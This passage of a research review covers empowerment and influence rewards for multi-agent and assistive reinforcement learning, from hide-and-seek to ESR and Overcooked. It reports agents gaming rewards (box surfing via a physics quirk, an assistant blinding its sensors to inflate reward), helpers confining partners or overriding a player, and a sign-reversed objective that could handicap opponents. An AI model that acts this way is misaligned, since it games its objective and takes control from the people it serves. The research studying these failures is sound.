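At first the hiders ran away. After about 25 million games they learned to build shelters from boxes and lock them. The seekers needed another 75 million games to learn to climb in with a ramp. Within 10 million more games, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before they built anything.

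After 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to get around this by moving a box to a locked ramp, climbing from the ramp onto the box and riding it to the shelter, which the simulated physics happened to allow. The hiders responded by locking every box they were not using.

By locking the ramps, the hiders took options from the seekers but could still undo the locks themselves. This was a mild form of confinement, because the seekers could still move around but could no longer reach the states that mattered. No term in the hiders' reward measured the seekers' empowerment. The hiders learned to lock the ramps by trial and error because it helped them hide.

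The hiders did not simply maximize their own empowerment either. A hider in a sealed shelter can reach fewer places in the next few steps than one in the open, so an agent maximizing only its short-term options would have little reason to shut itself in. The hiders gave up those options because the shelter kept them out of sight. They also restricted the seekers selectively, blocking only the few movements that led into the shelter.

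### When the players are no longer fully opposed

The hide-and-seek result is good evidence that an ordinary reward can lead an agent to restrict others without any explicit reward for doing so. It is weaker evidence about how often this would happen among agents with partly shared interests. Apart from a penalty for leaving the play area, whatever one team gained the other lost, so the hiders never had to weigh the benefit of locking a ramp against the loss of a seeker's help.

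The argument about deleting moves also fails when players' interests overlap. Removing the option to drive on the left can benefit every driver, including those who lose the option, because each can then rely on the others to keep right. Taking away a colleague's tools can hurt the person who takes them. In a task with shared goals, the number of options a player loses is therefore not enough to determine even who benefits.

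The hiders shared a goal with their teammates and used the locks differently with them. Teams of two and three locked 25 and 36 percent more boxes than a single hider did, and they often divided the work of building a shelter. Any member could undo a teammate's lock, so locking a box denied it only to the seekers. When Baker and colleagues gave each agent a private lock instead, learning could require far more games, perhaps partly because a private lock can obstruct a teammate as well as an opponent.

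## Rewards for influence in team tasks and social dilemmas

The hide-and-seek agents learned to restrict their opponents although nobody rewarded them for influence. Other researchers reward influence directly, mostly in games where the agents can gain by working together. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. A team's reward may arrive long after the action that earned it, so the agent also receives a bonus at each step:

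total reward = α · (task reward) + β · (influence bonus)

Here α and β are weights. If β is large enough, the agent will give up some task reward for influence, so the bonus can hurt task performance as well as help it.

### Influence on a partner's next move

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the bonus from actions the influencer did not take. The influencer predicts how its partner would have responded to each alternative and averages these predictions. The average describes a partner that takes no account of the influencer. The bonus for an action a measures how far the partner's behaviour departs from that average:

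c(a) = Σ p(b | a) · log₂ [p(b | a) / p(b)]

The sum runs over the partner's possible next actions b. The bonus, averaged over the influencer's own actions, equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions.

Suppose the partner must choose between two corridors, left and right. Whichever way the influencer steps, the partner heads for the corridor on that side nine times in ten. If the influencer steps each way half the time, it earns a reward of 0.53 bits per step.

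The partner may be following because the influencer's steps show where food is, or because the influencer's body blocks the other corridor. The bonus is the same in both cases, but the partner's empowerment over which corridor it enters is 1 bit in the first and zero in the second. Shah and colleagues point out that this reward does not depend on whether the influence benefits anyone. It also doesn't allow a choice of whose empowerment to maximize, as their altruistic agents do.

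### Rewarding an agent for being responsive

If the food is nearly always on the left, the influencer steps left 99 times in 100. The partner responds as reliably as before, but the mutual information falls to 0.025 bits because the influencer's steps hardly vary. The influencer could recover the bonus only by stepping right more often, which would usually be a mistake. The channel capacity is still 0.53 bits, because it depends on what the partner would do if the steps varied.

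Van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, therefore used the capacity as the bonus. They were concerned that agents trained together learn to expect particular behaviour from their partners instead of watching them, and fail when a partner changes. Their transfer empowerment runs from agent k's action to agent j's next action:

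E(k→j) = max over ω of I(Aᵏₜ; Aʲₜ₊₁ | sₜ)

Here s is the current state and ω is a distribution over k's actions. Training makes j react more reliably to k. This is the reverse of an influence objective, since j gains from k's control over it, much as Salge and Polani's robot gains from a person's control over it.

In one of their tasks, a speaker knows which landmark is the target and a listener has to move there. Both receive the same reward, which rises as the listener gets closer. In the easy version, the speaker has one symbol for each of three landmarks. In the hard version, it has five symbols for six landmarks, and there are six obstacles that only the speaker can see, so it has to steer the listener instead of naming the target.

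The researchers compared their bonus with Jaques and colleagues' reward and two methods without a bonus. DDPG trains each agent separately, while MADDPG uses all the agents' observations during training. In the hard version, the results were:

| Method | Reached the target | Average distance from it | Hit an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 30.1% | 0.653 | 60.8% |
| MADDPG | 40.5% | 0.260 | 49.4% |
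| Jaques and colleagues' reward | 31.5% | 0.360 | 51.2% |
| Transfer empowerment, speaker to listener | 61.1% | 0.072 | 31.1% |

In the easy version, the bonus made almost no difference to how often the listener reached the target (91.1 percent, against 92.0 for MADDPG).

For larger groups, the researchers tried *joint empowerment*, the capacity from all the agents' combined actions to the next state of the whole environment, which takes less computation than a separate value for every pair. When three agents had to cover three landmarks, it raised the success rate from MADDPG's 80.5 percent to 95.9 percent and cut the collision rate from 53.3 percent to 13.3 percent. In a simulation of three cars meeting at junctions, the collision rate fell from 12.7 percent to 5.6 percent. Joint empowerment is low where the agents have little room to manoeuvre, so these gains may come more from keeping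 space free than from reacting to a partner.

In the 2022 follow-up by van der Heiden and colleagues, transfer empowerment, a bonus for reacting to a partner, did worse than MADDPG in an easy speaker–listener task. The listener's average distance from the target was 0.414 with the bonus, compared with 0.221 for MADDPG. The two methods were about equal in a harder task. In the hardest task, where the listener could see neither the landmarks nor the obstacles, the bonus reduced the distance from 0.520 to 0.440 and obstacle hits from 60.3 to 26.6 percent. The bonus seems to hurt performance when a simple fixed code would be enough.

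Jaques and colleagues' reward left the listener farthest from the target in all three tasks. The comparison doesn't isolate the difference between actual and potential influence, because van der Heiden and colleagues used MADDPG's centralized training for their own method but not for Jaques and colleagues'. Neither of their studies paired the trained agents with unfamiliar partners, so the original concern about brittleness remains largely untested.

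In the hardest task, the speaker gained almost perfect control over the listener. Each symbol reliably produced one movement or made the listener wait, which the MADDPG listener never did. Obedience helps a listener that cannot see where it is going, but a mistaken speaker could presumably steer it into an obstacle just as reliably. The listener's own empowerment may not reflect this obedience, because its five actions lead to the same places whether it follows every message or none.

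### Apples as a test of cooperation

Jaques and colleagues tested their reward in two *social dilemmas*, games in which each agent can gain by exploiting the others but all do better if they cooperate. In both games, five agents collect apples worth one point each. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent cleans a river, and agents can't pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when there are fewer apples nearby, so picking too many can permanently strip the orchard.

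The researchers tried three versions of the bonus. In the basic version, some agents received it for influencing others, and the program had direct access to those other agents' policies. In the second, agents exchanged symbols, and the bonus trained only their choice of symbol. In the third, each agent learned to predict its peers and calculated its own bonus from those predictions. The table gives the group's total reward, alongside results for the learning algorithm A3C without a bonus and for an earlier method that penalizes unequal rewards but requires agents to see each other's rewards.

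| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| A3C | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through symbols | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with predicted peers | 392 | 588 |

Every version of the influence reward beat A3C in both games, but none beat inequity aversion in both.

In one recorded game of Cleanup, the influencer, shown in purple, moved only when it was going after an apple, so its movements came to signal whether apples were available. The other agents wandered while they waited for apples to grow. When the purple agent set off, a yellow agent could infer that there was an apple outside its own field of view, and it changed its plans.

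The symbols seem to have carried useful information too. An agent's influence rose above its own average in fewer than a tenth of time steps, which suggests that listeners ignored most messages. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, the agents that others influenced most tended to earn more reward, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Some of this correlation could come from settings that improved both influence and harvesting.

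### Weaker results and newer bonuses

Later tests of the same idea were less encouraging. In *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023) gave the influence reward to all five agents and tuned each method separately. In Cleanup, agents with the influence reward did only marginally better than agents with no bonus, and about as well as agents rewarded for curiosity. Agents that took account of one another's rewards did much better. In Harvest, most methods performed about equally well.

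The agents in that study trained for at most a million steps, whereas Jaques and colleagues took between 20 and 350 million steps just to phase in the basic bonus. Its results are therefore better evidence that the influence reward doesn't work quickly than that it doesn't work at all.

Heemskerk (2020), in *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, found no conclusive effect of such bonuses in either game. He used a different learning algorithm, PPO, without tuning it, and it failed in Harvest with or without a bonus. He also contributed to the games' open-source code, *Sequential Social Dilemma Games* (Vinitsky, Jaques and colleagues, 2019). The results published with that code also come from untuned PPO and don't include A3C, so they don't show whether the original result holds up.

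Recent work has become more selective about which influence to reward. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, give the example of two predators chasing prey. One can help by moving aside so that the other reaches a better position a few steps later, or it can cut across the other's path and spoil the hunt. Both actions strongly affect the partner, so the researchers multiply the influence bonus by a gate between 0 and 1:

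bonus = λ · gate(r + γV(s′) − V(s)) · influence

Here λ sets the size of the bonus, r is the team's immediate reward, V is the reward the team expects from a state onwards, and γ discounts future rewards. The expression in the inner brackets is high when a step goes better for the team than expected. Influence is the average difference between the teammates' predicted futures after the agent's actual action and after alternative actions.

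In the predator game, the full method scored 57.6, compared with 47.3 without the gate and 41.8 with the gate but only a one-step forecast. On three maps of the combat game StarCraft, the average win rate was 88.8 percent with the gate, 84.4 without it and 75.6 without any bonus. So even rewarding influence indiscriminately helped these teams, though less than rewarding selected influence. Looking ten steps ahead instead of three cut the win rate to 68.2 percent, lower than with no bonus, because the forecasts were too unreliable to separate strong effects from weak ones.

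The gate protects the team's reward but not the teammate's options, so an agent would still get the bonus for pinning a teammate in a corner if this helped the team.

*MIR* (2025) rewards an agent when its teammates observe something new, and *PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) rewards agents for leading one another to unfamiliar states. These objectives are closer to empowering teammates, but a new state can also leave a teammate with few options.

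Influence rewards were originally attractive because agents did not need to see one another's rewards. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) also works without that information, but does not reward influence. Each agent learns to estimate what it would earn in another's place and uses the estimate in an existing method such as inequity aversion. In Cleanup, the worst-off agent earned more than twice as much with this approach as when agents saw one another's true rewards.

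### Why influence went with cooperation

Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might influence another in an uncooperative way. Three features of their games made this less likely, but changes to the games could remove each of them.

The influenced agents had their own task reward, which mattered more than the speaker's. In Cleanup, symbols worked best when the researchers trained them only on influence, with no weight on apples. The listener still moved to get apples, so messages could keep changing its movements only if they helped it find some. If the listener had no task reward, an arbitrary code, such as turning left at one symbol and right at another, would earn as much influence as a useful one. If the listener's gain were the speaker's loss, theory suggests that the symbols would stop carrying information, and a speaker rewarded for influence would have to affect the listener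 in some other way.

The purple agent could also gain influence easily by sharing information. It could see apples that the yellow agent could not, and it only had to stand still to signal that there were none. This signal would be useless if every agent could see the whole map. If the purple agent could shut a gate or stand in a narrow passage, obstruction might become the easier way to earn the bonus. The agents did have a beam that took 50 points from whoever it hit, but the shooter lost a point with each shot.

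Finally, listeners could learn to ignore useless messages. Because the agents met repeatedly, a speaker that sent unreliable messages would lose its influence. This protection would be weaker if agents met only once, and it doesn't help a partner whose way is blocked. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) describes a set-up for studying coercion in which one agent can file binding reports against another, and enough reports about delays trigger a formal review of the other's role. The designers concede that so much authority is unrealistic, but the reported agent can't make the reports harmless by ignoring them.

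A reward can also weaken this protection. In the basic Cleanup experiment, the best setting also rewarded agents for being influenced. Like van der Heiden and colleagues' listener, these agents therefore had some reason to respond even to signals that did not help them find apples.

### Rewards went up, but did the partners keep their options?

None of these studies measured the influenced agent's own empowerment. They report rewards, win rates, collisions or how equally agents shared the apples. Joint empowerment is not a substitute, because a group can have a lot of it while one member has none. For example, when H drives P's cart among four cells, the two have 2 bits of joint empowerment, all from H.

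A small experiment by Jaques and colleagues comes closest to testing whether an influence reward gives partners more options. One agent starts trapped in a box, and the other can open the box or eat apples. An agent without the influence reward never opened the box once training had settled, while an agent with the reward opened it in 88 percent of games, usually within the first few steps. Here the influence reward clearly gave the partner more options.

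However, the apples in this experiment never ran out, so a free partner took nothing from the agent that released it. In Harvest, a free partner competes with the agent for apples. If the agent could also shut the box, it might gain more influence by controlling the lid than by leaving it open, like the H that preferred to keep control of a door.

Harvest also shows that a group's reward can rise when one member doesn't take part in the harvest. In some training runs, one agent never learned to pick apples, which made it easier for the others to harvest sustainably and produced a very high total reward. Jaques and colleagues excluded these runs. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes a version of Harvest in which agents can temporarily remove one another from play. Earlier work found that agents in this version learned to sustain the orchard by shutting out competitors rather than by restraint.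 Mohamed and colleagues likewise found that the most productive groups often left one agent with almost nothing.

Jaques and colleagues checked for inequality by multiplying each group's total reward by a measure of how equally its members shared it, and the influence reward still gave better results. That makes it less likely that a few agents took all the gains, but an agent can receive a fair share of apples and still have little choice about where to go.

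Higher team reward therefore doesn't show that partners kept their options. Researchers could check by comparing a partner's empowerment over several steps beside an agent trained with the influence bonus and beside one trained without it. Lower empowerment beside the first agent would reveal blocked corridors and closed gates. The purple agent's help probably wouldn't raise the yellow agent's empowerment, though, because the yellow agent could already walk to the hidden apple before it learned that the apple was there.

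## Assistants that widen a person's options without knowing the goal

A designer can reward a machine directly for leaving people with more options. More commonly, an assistive machine watches what a person does, estimates which goal would best explain those actions, and works towards that goal. If it infers the wrong goal, its help can prevent the person from reaching their real one.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, describe a robot that operates four doors, A to D. The person wants to go through C, but the robot infers that they want B and opens only that door. Mistakes like this happen when people don't behave as the robot's model predicts, or when their true goal isn't among the goals the robot considers.

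Of four doors, A to D, a robot with an empowering objective opens B and C for a person, because they lead to different places. Opening B alone lets the person reach two places, counting the room they are in, which gives them 1 bit of empowerment. Opening C as well makes it three places, or 1.58 bits. Opening A and D too would add nothing, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C.

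This robot doesn't need to guess where the person is going, but it does need to know what the person can do (they can't fit through A) and which outcomes count as different (C and D count as the same). Someone also has to choose a horizon.

The objective also assumes that being able to reach more outcomes will serve whatever goal the person has. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) use a theorem by Turner and colleagues to defend this assumption in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*. If one action leads to a set of future states, and another leads to a larger set that contains a copy of the first, an agent with a randomly drawn goal is more likely to do best by taking the second action. The theorem is about most goals, so a particular person's goal may be an exception.

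### Spread as a substitute for empowerment

Du and colleagues' method, Assistance via Empowerment (AvE), adds the person's empowerment, multiplied by a weight, to whatever reward the assistant already has for things like avoiding collisions. Calculating empowerment takes too long for an assistant that learns while a person is using it, so they also devised a substitute, which simulates several random sequences of actions from the current state and computes the variance of their end points.

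Variance measures how far apart the outcomes are, not how many there are. Suppose someone can end up 5 metres to the left or 5 metres to the right, with equal chance. The variance is 25 and their empowerment is 1 bit. If they could also stop at every metre in between, giving 11 equally likely end points, the variance would fall to 10 but their empowerment would rise to 3.46 bits. Variance also counts randomness as control, because a gust of wind can spread the end points. Du and colleagues therefore assume that noise is small and the same everywhere.

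They compared both versions against goal inference on a grid. A simulated person walks straight towards a goal cell but cannot move the heavy blocks in the way. The assistant can move the blocks and sees everything except the goal. In one set-up, two blocks trap the person in a corner, and in the other, four blocks surround them in the centre. Each assistant had 100 trials with random goals, and a trial failed if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps. The average step counts below exclude failed trials.

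| Assistant | Corner: success | Corner: steps | Centre: success | Centre: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.30 |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.80 |
| Variance substitute | 99% | 8.79 | 100% | 6.71 |
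| Assistant told the goal | 100% | 4.10 | 100% | 1.91 |

Goal inference worked better than maximizing the person's empowerment when its short list of candidate goals included the true one. When it failed, the assistant had usually put a block on top of the goal. The person then stopped beside the block, which left the assistant with no further evidence of its mistake. An assistant that maximized the person's empowerment would have moved the block away. Du and colleagues suggest combining the methods in an assistant that infers the person's goal when it can and otherwise widens their options.

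Goal inference might work better in practice than it did with the simulated person, because a real person standing next to a block on top of their goal would probably point at it. The empowering assistant succeeded without any such signal, though this took two or three extra steps in the centre.

### A copilot for a lunar lander

Du and colleagues next tested the variance substitute with people, in the video game Lunar Lander. The player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags, which most people find very hard. A copilot program receives data on the craft's motion and the player's last 20 inputs, but not on the flags. It replaces an input only if it rates that input sufficiently worse than the best one available.

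Both copilots in the comparison received a reward for landing at the right site. One also received a small bonus for the variance in the craft's end position across ten random continuations. The study therefore tested whether the bonus improves an assistant that is already learning a task, not whether an empowering objective is enough on its own.

The first tests used simulated pilots with different faults. The table gives the percentage of successful landings.

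| Simulated pilot | No copilot | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Steers sideways but never uses the main thruster | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

Twenty people then practised for 25 games and played 50 with each copilot, in varying order and without knowing how the copilots differed. They landed successfully 17 percent of the time without the bonus and 33 percent with it. They agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 on a 7-point scale, against 5.55). They also rated their own control higher with the bonus (4.7 against 3.6), but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions.

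The copilot with the bonus slowed and steadied the craft, though some participants noticed that they had less control over the side thrusters. The bonus measures how widely the craft's future positions vary, regardless of who is in control, and a copilot that ignored the player could keep the craft just as manoeuvrable. The player kept some control because the copilot could override only poor inputs and because only the player could see the flags.

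With too much weight on the empowerment bonus, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a hovering craft can still go in many directions and landing ends the game. The dungeon companion had the same problem when the player was one step from winning. Du and colleagues tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 and got the best results with 0.001, so they needed a measure of successful landings to decide how much empowerment was helpful.

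### Measuring choice by watching

AvE needs a simulator in which it can try out the person's actions. Franzmeyer and colleagues wanted a helper that could learn from watching alone. They call the agent it helps the *leader*, and they define three measures of the leader's choice:

- **Discrete choice** is the number of states the leader might be in after n steps.
- **Entropic choice** is the uncertainty about which of those states it will be in, H(Sₜ₊ₙ), given the helper's own actions over those steps.
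- **Immediate choice** is the uncertainty about the leader's next action, H(π(a | s)), where π is its policy.

In a world without randomness, entropic choice equals the leader's effective empowerment. Otherwise it is larger, because it includes uncertainty that the leader did not cause. If a stranger drives the leader's cart at random among four cells, the leader's entropic choice is 2 bits, but its empowerment is zero. If the helper drives the cart, entropic choice is correctly zero, because the calculation treats the helper's actions as known.

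Immediate choice takes the least computation but is the most prone to misleading scores. A leader halfway between two equally good apples has 1 bit of immediate choice, and a leader heading for the only apple has almost none. But a leader with nothing worth doing may pick its moves at random, which gives the highest possible score. The measure did track success in the games that Franzmeyer and colleagues tried. In a foraging game with a cooperative partner, the leader's immediate choice averaged 55 percent of its maximum and its success rate was 94 percent. With a random partner, the figures were 19 percent and 4 percent.

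### Opening a door, or blocking a hallway

Two small grids show how much the horizon matters. In the first, the leader can reach an apple only through a door that stays open while the helper stands on a switch. In the second, the door is always open and the apple is at the end of a dead-end hallway. The leader needs no help, but the helper can block the hallway by standing in its entrance. Franzmeyer and colleagues tried horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps and varied how much the helper valued the leader's later choices.

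Helpers that looked far ahead and gave weight to later choices opened the door and stayed out of the hallway. Short-sighted helpers did not reliably open the door. A helper that measured choice over a short horizon but still gave weight to later steps blocked the hallway, so the leader never reached the apple.

That helper confined the leader because it was trying to preserve the leader's choices. A leader in a dead end can reach few cells within a step or two, so dead ends score badly over a short horizon. The helper learns that the leader will walk into them and keeps it out. With a horizon of 12 steps, which covers the entire grid, a leader in a dead end can still reach every other cell. Blocking the entrance then reduces the number of cells the leader can reach, while letting it in does not. For a lone agent, a horizon this long makes every position score the same, but it remains useful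 here because the helper's position changes which cells the leader can reach at all.

The published implementation of AvE opened the door at horizons of two to five steps but kept the hallway clear only at one or two. A two-step horizon was the only one from 1 to 12 that worked in both grids. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect this is because AvE's variance mixes the helper's movements with the leader's.

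A designer could avoid the failure here by choosing the longest horizon, but in larger worlds that takes far too much computation. Franzmeyer and colleagues mention treating choice as a constraint, an idea borrowed from single-agent learning, as another possible remedy. For example, a helper that only had to keep the leader's choice above some minimum would have less reason to keep the leader out of a hallway.

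### Helpers compared with supervised partners

In three larger tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues compared their helpers with *supervised* ones, which learned directly from the leader's own reward.

In the foraging game, two agents must stand on different sides of an apple at the same time to collect it. The researchers trained a pair to do this, then kept one as the leader and replaced the other with a new helper rewarded only for how much choice the leader had about what to do next. The leader eventually collected about as many apples as it did with a supervised partner, and far more than with a random partner or one rewarded for exploring. A leader waiting at an apple for its partner has little choice about its next move, so the helper earns more reward by joining it.

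In a game of tag, three adversaries chase the leader, and three helpers, invisible to the other players, try to protect it. This time the helpers did much better than supervised helpers.

| Helpers | Times the leader was caught per game |
|---|---|
| None | 7.55 |
| Acting at random | 7.12 |
| Supervised, with a penalty for leaving the area | 6.80 |
| Rewarded for the leader's immediate choice, with the same penalty | 2.87 |

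The supervised helpers had more relevant information but were hardly better than no helpers. Franzmeyer and colleagues think this is because the supervised helpers' reward changed only when an adversary caught the leader, whereas immediate choice changes at every step as escape routes open and close. If so, the result shows that choice can be a good training signal, but it doesn't show that ignorance of the goal is an advantage. Supervised helpers might catch up with longer training or more frequent feedback.

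In the third task, which has no map, a helper receives one unit each of resources X, Y and Z every round and divides them between two consumers. One consumer uses X or Y and the other uses Y or Z, so they compete for Y. When the resources were divided randomly, consumers failed to get what they tried to consume 33.6 percent of the time. They failed 8.1 percent of the time with the supervised helper, and between 7.1 and 8.2 percent of the time with helpers that maximized choice.

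These helpers had no access to the leader's reward, but they had some indirect information about its preferences, because all three measures depend on what the leader does or might do under its policy, which was trained on its goal. In the foraging and tag games, the researchers also calculated immediate choice directly from the leader's policy instead of having the helper estimate it from observation. This isolates the effect of the objective, but it doesn't show how well helpers would do in those games if they had to rely on observation.

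### Predicting the future with and without the person's action

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses effective empowerment more explicitly. Its method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), estimates how much an observer could learn from the person's current action about the state a random number of steps later. The assistant then learns to act so that this amount is high now and in the future.

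ESR learns by matching. From recorded play, the program takes a present situation and a state that came later in the same game, and mixes that later state with others from elsewhere. One neural network learns to pick out the true continuation from the present state and both parties' actions. Another has to do so without seeing the person's action. Training on this kind of task is called contrastive learning, and a comparison of the two networks' scores gives the assistant's reward, up to a constant:

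reward = log [ p(s⁺ | s, aᴾ, aᴬ) / p(s⁺ | s, aᴬ) ]

Here s is the present state, s⁺ is the later one, aᴾ is the person's action and aᴬ is the assistant's.

Suppose the person ends up in the kitchen or the garden equally often, and a step to the left leads to the kitchen nine times in ten. If they step left, the reward is log₂(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.85 bits when they reach the kitchen and −2.32 bits when they reach the garden. The average, 0.53 bits, is the mutual information between the person's step and the place they reach. When blocks trap the person, their steps give no information about where they end up, and the reward is zero. The program has to observe what the person does, but it doesn't need a simulator or a list of goals.

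### A guarantee about the average goal

The ESR researchers also prove a link between this objective and the reward that a person earns. Let E be the person's effective empowerment, and let J be their average reward over all the goals they might have, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a long enough horizon,

J ≥ (e / β) · √E

where e ≈ 2.718 and β describes how reliably the person chooses better actions over worse ones. If β is 1 and E is 0.01 (in natural units instead of bits), the average reward is at least 0.27. If β is 2 and E is the same, the minimum drops to 0.14.

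The proof assumes that the person is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value to them. It also assumes that, before they act, every pattern of rewards over the states is equally likely, so no state is a more plausible goal than another. Finally, every state must eventually be reachable, which rules out crashes, deaths and landed spacecraft unless the world resets afterwards.

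Raising effective empowerment raises a lower bound on J, but J itself may not rise if it was already well above that bound. Because J is an average over goals, an assistant could raise it while making things worse for someone with an unusual goal. The board of seven useless switches shows why the assumption about goals matters. If a switch setting is as likely as anything else to be what the person wants, a robot that enables the switches is not making a mistake.

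The proof also depends on a link between the person's actions and their goal, which makes the result look less like a theorem about control. As the horizon grows without limit, the direct effects of a single action fade, because the state of the world eventually stops depending on where it started. But the person's goal persists, so their action now and the state much later are still related, since both reflect that goal. The proof uses this to show that effective empowerment can't exceed the information that the person's actions carry about their goal. So the assistant never has to name a goal, but in the limit where the guarantee applies, its objective favours situations in which the person's actions reveal one.

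### More blocks and a busy kitchen

The ESR researchers tested their method on a version of Du and colleagues' grid with 2, 5, 7 or 10 blocks. With two blocks, ESR and AvE earned similar rewards, though ESR learned more slowly. With more blocks, ESR did significantly better, and AvE did worse than an assistant that acted at random. A version of ESR that took the most empowering action at each step without planning ahead did far worse than the standard one.

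The next test environment was Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate recorded play took the role of the person. The *reward inference* assistant estimates the person's reward from their behaviour.

| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |
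| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |

ESR had the highest score in all three kitchens. Its lead over the other trained assistants was largest in the cramped room, but a random assistant also beat them there, possibly because it kept moving and didn't stand in the same doorway for long. ESR's lead over the random assistant, which ranges from 2.4 to 22 points, is therefore a better measure of how much it helped. No assistant in the comparison knew the true reward, so the results don't show how much room for improvement remained.

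In one recorded game, the ESR assistant waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. Filling the second pot might have produced a soup sooner, but adding to the same pot made the person's choice of pot matter, which is what the assistant's objective rewards. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether a cook would find this considerate or exasperating.

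### Staying out of people's way

Moving through a crowd is an easier task for an empowering assistant. The robot that van der Heiden and colleagues trained using people's empowerment moved more smoothly than the SARL robot. Its jerk, a measure of sudden changes in acceleration, was 0.51, while the SARL robot's was 0.77. In one crossing, the SARL robot arrived when only two of the five people had reached their destinations. The other robot waited for people to pass, and all five had reached theirs by the time it arrived.

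*In Search of a Lost Metric* (Baddam, Chalaki and colleagues, 2025) uses people's empowerment to evaluate robots rather than to train them. It tests four navigation methods in 500 simulated crossings each. People's empowerment fell as everyone converged on the centre, recovered afterwards, and was lower in larger crowds. It changed gradually, while a standard discomfort measure stayed at zero until somebody came too close. Average empowerment differed significantly between some of the methods.

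However, a method that rarely reached its destination could still score well, because a collision ended the simulation early, often before crowding had lowered the average for long. Baddam and colleagues recommend reporting success separately, and they say user studies are needed to test whether the measure matches what people feel.

### Options that people don't want or would give up

Replacing empowerment with effective empowerment partly solves the problem of useless options. If a person never touches the seven switches, their actions carry no information about the switches' later states, so an ESR assistant gains nothing by enabling the switches. But if the person flips switches out of boredom, the assistant's reward goes up. The change can also make the assistant overlook an option that someone rarely uses but badly needs, such as a fire exit. Heitzig and Potham, and also *Model-Based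 Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), instead define power by the goals a person can attain.

Some goals require giving up options. The ESR paper gives the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has far fewer choices of holiday. It says an assistant should not discourage such a decision, but offers no way to prevent this. A longer horizon would help only if the child eventually brought enough new options to make up for the lost ones, and few people would decide whether to have a child by counting options.

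Combining empowerment with some knowledge of the goal is a more promising reply. The lander copilot's reward for landing outweighed the attraction of hovering as long as the empowerment bonus had a small weight. But an assistant most needs to know the person's goal when that goal is unusual, and that is also when it is most likely to infer the wrong one.

### What the assistant sees

The ESR researchers warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might do so to earn reward without helping. They don't give an example, but suppose it rains on half of all mornings, and a person takes an umbrella only when it rains. If the assistant sees the rain, seeing the umbrella adds no information about whether the streets will be wet, so the reward is zero. If it closes the blinds in the morning and opens them later, it can predict perfectly from the umbrella whether the streets will be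 wet, so it wrongly credits the person with 1 bit of control over the weather.

This can happen because effective empowerment is calculated from watching what people do, and people act on things the assistant may not see. Channel capacity avoids the problem if the calculation varies actions independently of the weather, as a simulator can. An assistant that has to learn by watching could use a fixed set of sensors that it can't switch off, but the same error would occur if those sensors didn't detect the rain.

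### Doors that somebody has to hold

Du and colleagues hope that an empowering objective will keep assistants from helping in ways that constrict people. In their example, a person faces a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could clear a path and let the person walk, or carry them to the far end, which makes them passive. The objective scores clearing the path higher than carrying someone who has no say in where they go. But it may score clearing the path the same as carrying the person wherever they ask, like the driver who takes the cart wherever P points.

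The door example from Franzmeyer and colleagues shows how a calculation can miss this kind of dependence. The door closes when the helper steps off the switch, so the leader can get through to the apple only while the helper stays on it. To simplify the forecast, the researchers assumed that the helper would stay in place for the whole horizon. The calculation therefore gives a door the helper holds open the same value as one it has wedged open permanently. If the helper left after the leader had gone through, the leader would be shut in on the far side.

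One remedy would be to calculate how much choice the leader would have if the helper left after a few steps. A helper that could either hold the door or wedge it open would then have reason to wedge it. None of the three assistance methods includes such a calculation, and their experiments measure performance only while the assistant is present. In the lander study, for example, participants did not go back to flying alone at the end, so it is unknown whether they had learned to land with the steadier copilot or had come to rely on it.

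### Changing the sign

The ESR researchers point out that reversing the sign of their assistant's reward produces an agent that minimizes a person's empowerment, and they suggest that somebody might use one to handicap political opponents. Guckelsberger and colleagues' adversary minimized a player's empowerment in a dungeon game, but it needed a model of the game to work out what the player could do. ESR needs only to observe the person's actions and their results, so it could in principle work in environments that nobody has modelled.

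Even when an assistant is rewarded for increasing people's empowerment, somebody has to decide whose empowerment counts. ESR assumes there is one person to help, and when there are several, a designer can choose one as the target. Yang and colleagues examine how this choice affects the people the assistant isn't trying to help.

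## When helping one person confines another

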